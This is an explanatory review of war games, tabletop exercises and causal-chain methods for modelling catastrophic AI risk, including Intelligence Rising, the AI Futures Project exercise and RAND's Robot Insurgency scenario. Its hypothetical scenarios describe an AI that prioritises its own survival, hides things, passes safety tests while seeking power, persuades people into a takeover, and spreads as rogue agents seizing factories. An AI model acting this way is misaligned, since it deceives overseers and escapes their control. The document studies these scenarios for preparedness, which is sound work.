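# War games and causal-chain methods for describing how AI could cause mass harm

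## Why do analysts try to describe AI catastrophes concretely?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals with the chance that AI systems, or people using them, will cause harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths or the breakdown of political order across many countries. Analysts can't study such an event from past records, the way insurers study house fires, so they have to describe it before it occurs. They use two kinds of method. In one, people play out the future in role-playing exercises or written stories. In the other, analysts break a harm into causal steps and work out what each step would require.

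Much of the recent work responds to the complaint that accounts of AI catastrophe are too vague. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, objected that AI safety researchers mostly discuss loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", which show that a catastrophe is conceivable but give people nothing to act on. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, repeated the phrase and added that step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity were notably lacking. The complaint fits much of the older literature, which argues from the general nature of intelligent agents and stops before describing the harm. But it is a little harsh, because Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation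 Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, had already reported on 43 sessions of a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI.

The claim that AI may escape human control is hard to check until someone breaks it into steps, each of which is a smaller claim. Researchers can test whether a model can do what one step requires. Emergency planners can prepare for another, and regulators may find a place to interrupt the chain.

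Analysts describe AI catastrophes concretely partly because capability tests don't show who would use a model, against what target or by what route. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's test score measures a source of risk, which makes it only one input to a risk estimate. There is now also a legal reason. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out "systemic risk modeling" with state-of-the-art methods. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the code doesn't define "state of the art" and that the field has no consensus on it.

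Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, argues that forecasting has worked poorly for this subject. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) debated for months, and their views on AI still did not converge. Forecasting is hard here partly because forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, and many of these questions involve events with no precedent. Scenarios face the same lack of precedent, but they let a planner check whether a policy would work in several different futures without first predicting which one will happen.

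### The terms

Kahn's *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) describes *scenarios* as "attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events". A scenario's author may present these events as possible, plausible or likely. A story in which two countries race to build advanced AI and then sign a treaty is a scenario, even if nobody in it is harmed.

A *pathway* is narrower. It is a step-by-step account of how a starting condition leads to a stated harm. Touzet and colleagues, who call this a risk scenario, give a simple example. A company releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. Someone adapts the model for attacks, existing defences fail to detect them, and part of a country's power grid goes down.

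The *hazard* in that example is the model's skill at deception. A hazard is something that could cause harm, even if it is harmless for now, like petrol in a tank. *Risk modelling* means tracing how a hazard could lead to a concrete harm, with or without numbers. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what means. It might describe a criminal gang that sends such messages to the staff of an electricity company. Writers use these terms differently. Touzet and colleagues usually expect a threat model to include an adversary who intends harm. Chin prefers "risk modelling" for the wider activity because some AI harms involve no attacker. Convergence Analysis applies "threat model" to any description of a route to existential catastrophe.

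*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm. Chin sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, which a bad enough pandemic could cause. *Existential risk* is a subset, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. It includes a worldwide tyranny that could never end, even if everyone survived it. A massive cyberattack would not directly cause an existential catastrophe, but Convergence Analysis notes that a lesser disaster might indirectly raise or lower the risk, by weakening a society's ability to cope with the next threat or by frightening it into taking precautions.

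*Loss of control*, the hardest of these terms to define, broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and records wide disagreement among experts about how likely or severe such cases are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively giving control away and AI systems actively undermining it. A small passive example would be a welfare office that hands its decisions to a system until no official can take them back, and an active one would be a system that switches off its own monitoring. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead describes a scale of outcomes, from "deviation", where the damage is slight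 and easy to halt, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but can still be halted, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and persistent. Analysts who disagree about the odds of losing control may well be thinking of different points on that scale.

### Two families of method

The first family of methods follows events forward in time as people's choices shape them. Its main form is the *war game*, an exercise in which people play actors with conflicting aims and their decisions change what happens next. A *tabletop exercise* is a short, discussion-based version that usually lasts a few hours. *Adjudication* means deciding what follows from each move, and it can rely on a facilitator, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. In the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, players represent governments and technology companies, and their choices determine whether their race ends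 in agreement or conflict. Written scenarios also belong to this family, although a single author may make every actor's choices.

In the second family, analysts start from a hazard or a harm and ask which steps must connect the two. They can work backward from the failed power grid, listing the combinations of failures that would be enough to cause it. Engineers call the resulting diagram a *fault tree*. Or they can work forward from the release of the phishing model, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works, which produces an *event tree*. Like a war game, an event tree runs forward in time, but it represents people as steps that succeed or fail, so it has no players who could surprise the analyst.

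### Where the methods came from

The Prussian army adopted the first professional war game in 1824. Its inventor, a lieutenant named Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, demonstrated it to several generals. According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), the chief of the general staff exclaimed, "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" Within weeks a royal edict ordered a set for every regiment. Players worked as a staff team over a topographic map, moving tokens drawn roughly to the map's scale, while facilitators applied the rules, which the players did not need to know.

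War gamers were already debating how far to trust rules and how far to trust an umpire's judgement. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* describes how the procedures grew more detailed and many players began to exploit them to win instead of studying military problems. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, compared 18 rulebooks published between 1824 and 1903 and found that only a very small number gave up dice. This mostly contradicts the usual story that a "free" version, with no dice and every result left to the facilitator, replaced the older one from the mid-1870s.

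Nuclear weapons made the question more pressing, because there had never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers to learn from. In the mid-1950s two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, each built a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both from the archives. The mathematicians' version represented the world in quantities. Players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, and a table fixed the losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack. The target of a first strike lost half its capital and 30 per cent of its population. Players used the bomb readily. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union began by using it, and the third player, a fictional Middle East, then occupied them both.

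The social scientists thought this absurd. In their version, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956, regional specialists played governments and could try any move unless the referees ruled it unreasonable. Moves were secret, but referees could leak them, accurately or in distorted form. A "Committee on Nature" introduced famines, deaths of leaders and other events outside any government's control. The last round took most of a month and included three senior diplomats. No one used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds, and one observer wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". The design spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games that the researcher Reid Pauly later examined.

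The article credits realism, which it argues engaged the players' emotions and moral intuitions. That may be right, but the two RAND games also differed in their rules, secrecy and players, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Still, two groups in the same building gamed the same rivalry within the same few years and got opposite results about nuclear use. This raises the question of how much of any finding from a war game about AI comes from its designers' choices.

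Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, made the written scenario a distinct analytical tool in the 1960s. Part of his argument for it was psychological. Analysts who deal only in abstractions can avoid the details, because no one set of details seems more worth examining than another. Working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases helps. Critics called scenarios paranoid or so unrealistic that they mislead. Kahn replied that planners have to think about how things go wrong, and that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", so a bad one doesn't discredit the method. The reply has some force, but it also makes the method very hard to fault. Kahn conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing to help analysts with possibilities they leave out.

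*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how scenarios spread from American thermonuclear defence projects to company planning from the late 1960s. The best-known case is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work he describes in *Scenarios* (1985). Wack knew Kahn's approach and first tried it at Shell's French company, combining two uncertainties (how much natural gas there would be, and whether France would open its oil market) to get four futures. These were obvious and did not help anyone make decisions. Top managers responded in much the same way to a more careful set for the whole group. The scenarios became more useful when Shell's planners studied the actors. They went through the producing countries one by one and saw that Iran's reserves would fall quickly relative to its output in every scenario, which gave Iran a reason to want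 higher prices instead of more production.

Harvard Business Review (2013) dates the first oil-price scenarios to reach Shell's senior executives to mid-1971, about two years before the oil crisis. The editors' introduction to Wack's 1985 article claimed only that Shell's management was prepared for the eventuality of the crisis, "if not the timing". The magazine strategy+business goes further, crediting Shell's scenarios with advance warning of events including the 1973 crisis, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives, reports that Wack himself claimed the 1972 scenarios had let Shell foresee the price rise, but it treats much of the success story as myth-making. It also presents the scenarios as a means of persuasion, which Shell shared with British and American policymakers to alert them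 to the threat from the oil-producing countries. Even so, Madureira, who examined what Western analysts could have known before the shock, counts Wack and his colleague Ted Newland among three men who guessed what was coming. The foresight therefore seems to have been real, but it is a single case, famous because it succeeded, and so is weak evidence of how often scenario planning works.

The second family of methods came from industrial safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues identify as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This procedure relies on engineers being able to list most of the ways a system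 might fail before it does, which they can nearly do for a reactor. Such a list is harder to make for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings through internal processes that its own developers don't fully understand. Most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative.

### Four questions

Safety engineers often define risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be, a triplet that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981. For judging an account of AI catastrophe, it is more useful to ask whether the catastrophe can happen, how likely it is, where someone could stop it, and how people would respond.

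Analysts can show that a harm could happen by describing one pathway to it in which every step is possible. Failing to find such a pathway proves much less, because they may have missed one. A pathway that meets this standard is plausible but not necessarily probable. Estimating its likelihood requires records of similar events, measured success rates or careful expert judgement, along with an account of how the steps depend on one another. Written scenarios rarely include any of these.

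Analysts can sometimes find where to stop a harm without estimating how likely it is. If a fault tree shows that every route to the failed power grid passes through one safeguard, they can argue for strengthening that safeguard without knowing the odds. But a tree drawn in advance represents people as parts with fixed behavior. It won't show that a government under pressure might switch the safeguard off, or that a rival might mistake a precaution for a threat. War games are meant to bring out moves like these, though their results are evidence about particular players under particular rules, as the two games at RAND showed.

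## How does a role-playing game about the AI race work, and what have players done?

In a role-playing game about the AI race, players run governments and companies and decide what to do as AI improves. A report that players usually raced each other means little unless the reader knows what else the rules allowed.

### The parts of a policy war game

Players split into teams, each with a role, some goals and some knowledge of its own position. In each turn, the teams talk and bargain, then commit to moves, some in the open and some that only the facilitator sees. The facilitator works out the consequences and describes the new state of the world. After the game, there is usually a debrief where the facilitator reveals what was hidden and players dispute the results they found odd.

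*Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, uses "war game" broadly enough to include chess and Dungeons & Dragons. The rules of chess determine the result of every move, while in more open-ended games players state their moves in ordinary language and an adjudicator proposes the outcome. Games about AI are mostly open-ended, because nobody can list everything a government might try in response to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

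A player can then announce almost any action, and somebody has to decide whether it works. In the simplest games, the facilitator decides. Some designers use a matrix, a table for scoring an action by the resources a team has committed to it. Others appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate, which helps when players might suspect the facilitator of steering the game. Dice can settle cases where an action could plausibly succeed or fail, although someone still has to choose the odds.

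The American policy group ARI complains that the results of military war games often go unrecorded or unshared, so only the participants learn from them. Records matter more for open-ended games than for chess, because nobody can reconstruct an adjudicator's reasoning from how the game ended.

War games also vary widely in length. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the shortest kind, the *decision game*, as an exercise of an hour or two in which participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why. Their answers usually have no consequences in the game, so nobody has to adjudicate. Tabletop exercises take longer to prepare, and players' moves usually have consequences. Full-scale war games run for several days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year or more to plan. They give the most detailed picture of how decisions interact, but they take so much of the experts'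 time that they are hard to repeat.

Elizabeth Bartels, who studies war games as an aid to policy, sorts them by purpose instead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her four types:

- *System exploration* games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it could develop.
- *Alternative conditions* games vary the situation that players face, so that organisers can compare the decisions they make.
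- *Innovation* games are a search for options that depart from current policy.
- *Evaluation* games let organisers judge players' actions against a standard.

A single session can turn up a new idea, but testing whether secrecy makes leaders more aggressive requires running the game with and without secrecy, preferably many times, and changing nothing else.

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox argue for using role-play to study AI. Drawing on earlier researchers, they say role-play suits a problem when the outcome depends on several parties reacting to each other, nobody knows the full range of options, and many complex organisations may have to work together. It also helps if large changes are likely and the parties are in conflict. An AI race meets all of these conditions, so role-play is a sensible tool for studying it, though not necessarily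 an accurate one.

### A turn of *Intelligence Rising*

The best-documented game of this kind is *Intelligence Rising*. It grew out of an exercise that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) first tried in July 2017. For two years the exercise had almost no rules. Players picked their own roles and could attempt whatever they had time to think of. The designers wanted them to be realistic but not timid, and suggested that about one action in ten be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely. A game had four to eight turns, each covering a year or two.

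The results were varied and sometimes strange. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China about to found a small city on Mars. Newspaper sources in that world had confirmed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. Avin and colleagues struggled to find patterns across games like this, and outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works, so in 2019 they built a more structured version.

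Four teams play the game. In the early structured version, they were the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Tencent. Each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory.

A turn begins with negotiation. Each team then writes down up to two "policy actions", which can be anything the players can describe. The limit is meant to make attention scarce. A government that uses both actions on a trade dispute, for example, has none left to deal with a laboratory that is about to do something dangerous.

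The team also decides where to put its researchers. In the 2020 version, it divided a limited number of units of "talent" between basic research and products. Research moves the team along a *technology tree*, a chart of which advances depend on which others. Advances also unlock products and capabilities that a team can develop for money or power. A company can therefore pursue profits now or gamble on research that may transform its position later. Teams may keep either their policy actions or their research secret from the others.

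Each team commits to its actions before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves the actions all at once, but answers secret ones privately. To decide the results, the facilitator looks at each team's budget and its scores for "hard" power (mostly military), "soft" power (persuasion and influence) and "cyber" power. Players use these resources to act, and the results raise or lower them. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for every unit of talent it had assigned to a project, so a large research effort was more likely to succeed but could still fail. The designers also tracked "world chaos", a single measure of instability representing all the side effects of AI that no team had dealt with.

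When the pandemic forced the game online in 2020, the designers simplified the tree into two lanes. One follows AI that models language and the world, and the other follows AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. They added "concerns", harmful consequences of AI products that players can spend effort to reduce. They also wrote down how each team could win and how everyone could lose together.

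The fourth and highest level of the tree leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. This can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or a collection of AI services with no such agent in charge. The rules only partly settle whether the system a team has built is safe, and facilitators have differed on this and on what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company.

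### One game, move by move

One online game, whose facilitator and players later published their recollections, shows how these rules work together. The US team spent much of the game arranging an international agreement to stop research that made AI more capable and share research that made it safer. The United States would police Alphabet, and China would police Tencent. But the facilitator controlled the companies that nobody was playing, and those companies kept advancing.

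Meanwhile, the Chinese player, who had played before, had been building cyber power through secret moves since the first turn. When China came close to winning, the US team privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI.

The US team had already used both of its policy actions for that turn, and one member remembered sitting in frustration for two minutes. China spent three points of hard power and seven of cyber power on an attack against Alphabet's headquarters and servers. This left Alphabet with one unit of talent to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States responded with nuclear weapons, but too late to stop a Chinese-led coalition from gaining a decisive advantage. China checked the safer kind of system for years, then the facilitator rolled a ten-sided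 die to determine whether it was safe, and it was. China used it to establish its rule over the world.

A planner might well miss this sequence, in which an agreement broke down because its main sponsor became afraid of losing under it, and the breach then gave a rival a respectable reason to attack. But the turning point came about partly because Alphabet's player, who had wanted to do the research in secret, didn't understand how secret moves worked. The facilitator thought afterwards that a company announcing its own violation was less realistic, and that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could hide it.

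The scoring also affected what people did. One team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams couldn't all win. A member of the US team later regretted weakening the agreement and wished for a version with a shared victory. The player thought the early preference for cooperation had come from personal taste, because nothing in the game rewarded it. Real governments may face similar incentives, but if the designers only assumed this when they set the scoring, a broken agreement in the game is weaker evidence about governments than it seems.

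### What the facilitators remember of 43 games

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Three people facilitated them, sometimes jointly. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38. These groups included university courses, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurance companies. A typical game had 8 to 12 players.

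The players knew far more about AI than the public does. In at least 10 games most of them worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 others most were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the play more realistic, and it probably did for the technology. But someone who works on AI policy may not know how a defence minister behaves in a crisis, and people who already expect a dangerous race may be quicker to start one.

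The evidence is mainly what the facilitators remembered. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form with a narrative of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they did this for only 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator a summary of his own forms to refresh his memory. Each facilitator then separately listed his answers to three questions: what policymakers needed to know, which storylines and behaviour kept recurring, and how running the game had changed his own views. In a joint session they sorted the answers into clusters and discussed them.

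This is a reasonable way to collect experience, and better than asking three people to write down their impressions. But some of the games were nearly four years old by then, and dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones. The facilitators had also been sharing lessons throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. The storylines are best taken as things that happened often enough to be remembered, but they don't reliably show how often.

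Companies raced to reach the top of the technology tree. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quotes the designers as saying that firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Players also stole models from one another, which made cybersecurity far more important than many people would expect in a game about research. A team that is behind can erase years of a rival's lead with one theft, so the leader has to spend on protection as well as progress.

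Countries and companies tended to form blocs. When a government saw that it was falling behind, it sometimes used military force to prevent the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This is perhaps the most useful storyline because it challenges the idea that winning the race brings safety. The closer the leader gets to deployment, the more reason a rival has to act while it still can. Players reached some international agreements, but few were robust. Unexpected crises could also change the direction of a game.

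In most games, the companies' progress outran the governments' ability to deal with its effects. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and even when they planned ahead, they often didn't plan far enough. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The result therefore partly reflects the game's design, though the players had the chance to act early and mostly didn't take it.

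Something similar applies to the lessons for policymakers, such as the claim that very few companies and states have the power to steer AI. The argument for this claim rests on events outside the game, chiefly the concentration of talented researchers at the laboratory DeepMind in 2019 and, later, the cost of the chips that AI needs. The claim may well be true, but the designers built that concentration of power into the rules, so playing the game 43 times adds no evidence for it.

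Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper about it, and they admit that they steered its stories, both openly and unintentionally. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. The players came largely from circles already concerned about AI, and nearly half of the games took place in the United Kingdom.

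Players also portrayed some governments unrealistically. In the game described above, the person playing China suspected afterwards that he had been too calculating about foreign opinion, and that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home. A player on the US side wasn't sure whether he had acted like a real administration or like an altruist placed in one. If experienced and thoughtful players have these doubts, the storylines about states deserve less confidence than those about companies.

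The game's designers deliberately set AI progress faster than they expected, and real progress was then closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. Players were therefore practising at a more realistic pace than the designers intended. This should count in favour of exploring futures that seem too fast, but it gives little reason to trust the rest of the game, because the designers, not the players, chose the pace, and they didn't mean it as a prediction.

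The published study can't show whether playing changes how people think, because it collected no data from the players. An earlier version of the paper announced a separate evaluation of participants by Lara Mani, who helped to design the online game, and her colleagues. The project's page at Cambridge, CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, describes an evaluation that combines surveys before and after play with observation and the facilitators' assessments, and says that papers will follow shortly. None seems to have appeared, which is a serious gap for a game whose main purpose is teaching. Avin and colleagues found that most players of the early version wanted to play again, which shows that they enjoyed it.

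### The AI Futures Project's exercise

A second game, a tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people, starts much later in the AI race. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has run more than 30 versions of it. The exercise takes about four hours, roughly as long as *Intelligence Rising*. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. About 25 sessions also informed the nonprofit's written scenario, *AI 2027*.

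The exercise begins in April 2027 of that scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's *weights*, the numbers that a trained model consists of, and can run its own copy. The designers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. In a 2026 session called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance moved the start to January 2028 and replaced the superhuman programmer with an AI that works like a capable remote employee.

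This game starts with a race and a theft, two things that *Intelligence Rising* players brought about themselves. If its players also race, that doesn't confirm the result from *Intelligence Rising*, because the race was part of the setup.

The games also differ in how they set the pace of research. In *Intelligence Rising*, a team advances by assigning researchers and rolling dice, and it can choose to do something else instead. In the AI Futures exercise, AI improves at the speed set in the forecast, and each half-hour turn covers between one and three months. Players can still try to slow it down, and in some games they agreed to pause. But they start with very little time and mostly have to work out how to cope with the technology.

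The largest difference is that somebody plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took that role among a dozen players. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he writes that he first had to roll dice to find out what his character valued. The designers leave this to chance because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their makers want. Adler rolled badly and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The AI became more capable every round, including at training more powerful successors.

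With a person in this role, the AI can bargain, hide things and react to what the humans do. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, a dangerous system appears mainly as a bad result when somebody tries to build it. But Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his. The game could therefore make an AI's strategy look clumsier than it would be. It could also make the AI look too capable, because the facilitator decides how well its attempts at persuasion or hacking work. One player who saw an AI take over largely by persuading people doubted that real systems would be quite so persuasive.

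Like most open-ended games, this one depends heavily on the facilitator, whom the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance calls "Reality". This person plays everyone who has no player and rolls dice when a result is truly uncertain. A participant in another session wished he could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that it was limited by how quickly the facilitator could make decisions. He also thought he had learned about as much from a similar game that took an hour and a half, while this one took more than six hours. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten *Intelligence Rising* and that it just didn't work, although a reduced version takes about three hours.

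Most sessions of the AI Futures exercise end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This is not surprising, since the players start within months of it. The superintelligence follows human intentions in some sessions but not in others. Governments may do almost nothing and let power pass to the leading company. The AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks always occur, that China sometimes invades Taiwan, and that a few games have escalated to a third world war, but it gives no counts.

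The exercise becomes more informative when the designers change one thing and play again. A participant has described two such variants. In one, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than he expects in reality. It led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, everyone else behaved roughly as usual, and the AIs won easily.

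His explanation is bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more allies, so if the talks fail it can keep racing and probably win. China will so accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the game with the American-led pause, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer the leading country if that country isn't worried.

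In the same game, missile strikes on data centres had an effect that few people would have planned for. They destroyed much of the world's computing power, so a month of chip production in Taiwan, where most new chips are made, became a larger share of what remained. This made Taiwan far more important than before. The AI also passed the American companies' safety tests, which checked for flagrant misbehaviour, because it sought power without doing anything flagrant.

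In Bartels's terms this is close to an alternative conditions game, but each condition was played only once, and events differed between the two sessions. The explanation about bargaining power is more useful than the two results because people who weren't there can examine it. It may still depend on how the Chinese team played. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, thought China could have been bolder and pressed for a deal earlier. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time to find allies.

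## What do crisis exercises with government officials show?

In *Intelligence Rising*, players may reach a disaster or avoid it. The exercises researchers run for government officials often start after a disaster has begun. The officials have to decide what the government should do next and, in some sessions, what it should have prepared beforehand.

### The "Day After" format

RAND's format for these exercises dates from the early 1990s, when its researchers were studying the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force. More than 200 people took part, from government agencies, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research organisations. In every series, the designers assumed that someone had used nuclear weapons, and teams worked out options for a fictional president.

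The players' advice depended heavily on which crisis they faced. Most leaned towards staying out of a nuclear conflict between two South Asian states, and out of a Soviet breakup in which Moscow lost control of its arsenal. When the threat was to an ally in Korea or to American interests in the Middle East, the dominant view was in favour of military action, preferably without nuclear weapons. The exercises didn't show how likely any of the four crises was, and Millot and colleagues called the project "fundamentally exploratory in nature".

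RAND has since adapted the format to AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, while the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present one, so players can't assume that anyone has fixed today's weaknesses.

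In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They ask questions, discuss what it means for the country, review options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and agree on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually worse. The players advise again, then look back at their first answers.

In some sessions the facilitator also asks players to *backcast*, or work back from the crisis to what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it. For example, if players wanted to switch off every hacked delivery robot in a city but couldn't, they would ask who could have built an off switch, whether the manufacturers would have agreed to it, and what law might have required it.

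A note-taker records the discussion. RAND analysts then search the notes for the judgements that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them "playbooks") they wished someone had written. The analysts also count needs that the discussion only implied. This is reasonable, because people in a hurry don't spell everything out, but it gives the organisers some influence over the findings.

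A "Day After" session is a tabletop exercise but barely a war game, because nobody plays the attacker and the designers write both turns in advance. The second turn is the same whatever players advise in the first, so there is little to adjudicate, and a player who recommends isolating a data centre never learns whether that would have worked. The format can show what officials would ask for and where they would disagree, but not whether their plan would succeed.

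### Rogue agents and the question of blame

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

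The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could rule out the right response a week later.

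Some of these results reflect the exercise's design, since the designers withheld the culprit's identity and asked the players to think about attribution. The more useful result is that the main responses interfered with each other, which gives planners a reason to look for measures that make sense whoever is to blame. The players suggested hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

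Many players thought the government's current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They based the second judgement on how far the AI had already spread, which the scenario's designers had decided. Players would presumably have been more hopeful if the AI had been slower or clumsier. Their complaints about the government depend less on the scenario. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, whether anyone could shut down only the riskiest ones, or how to reach the companies that made them, some of which would be abroad. They also wanted experts who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, and many noted that most such people work for private companies.

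All four groups that played the 2025 scenario wanted to shut down infected systems, but players thirty years earlier took nearly the opposite view. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six "Day After" exercises about attacks on computer networks during a fictional conflict with Iran. Officials and industry representatives broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in a crisis. The earlier and later players may have disagreed because a hacked robot is dangerous in a way that a hacked telephone exchange isn't. But in the 2025 scenario, the government was also considering a shutdown from the first turn, so the players were partly responding to an idea they had been given.

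Something similar happened in the earlier exercises. RAND itself introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of networks and procedures that would keep the country running under attack. The players liked it but weren't sure how anyone would build it, and Molander and colleagues then recommended studying whether it was feasible. An idea given to officials in a simulated crisis may still be good, but their approval is weaker evidence of that than if they had come up with it themselves.

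The groups in the Robot Insurgency exercise also noticed different things. All of them wanted large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments in the second turn, but only one is recorded as pointing out that a rogue AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they planned to use. Two groups discussed how the public would react. They disagreed over whether to encourage civilians to destroy possibly dangerous machines, since frightened people might also destroy the ones needed to end the crisis. These differences are a good reason to repeat an exercise with different people, as RAND did. They also mean that a group's plan may omit something only because nobody thought of it in two hours.

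Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session, which had no analysts, so officials made up only six of the 39 players in the other three. Smith and colleagues chose a mixture deliberately, because nobody knows which kind of experience will matter in an AI crisis. But they don't report what the officials wanted separately from what the analysts wanted. A comparison of the fourth session with the others would have been interesting, though imperfect, because they also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions.

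### Preparedness for a pandemic and for criminal misuse

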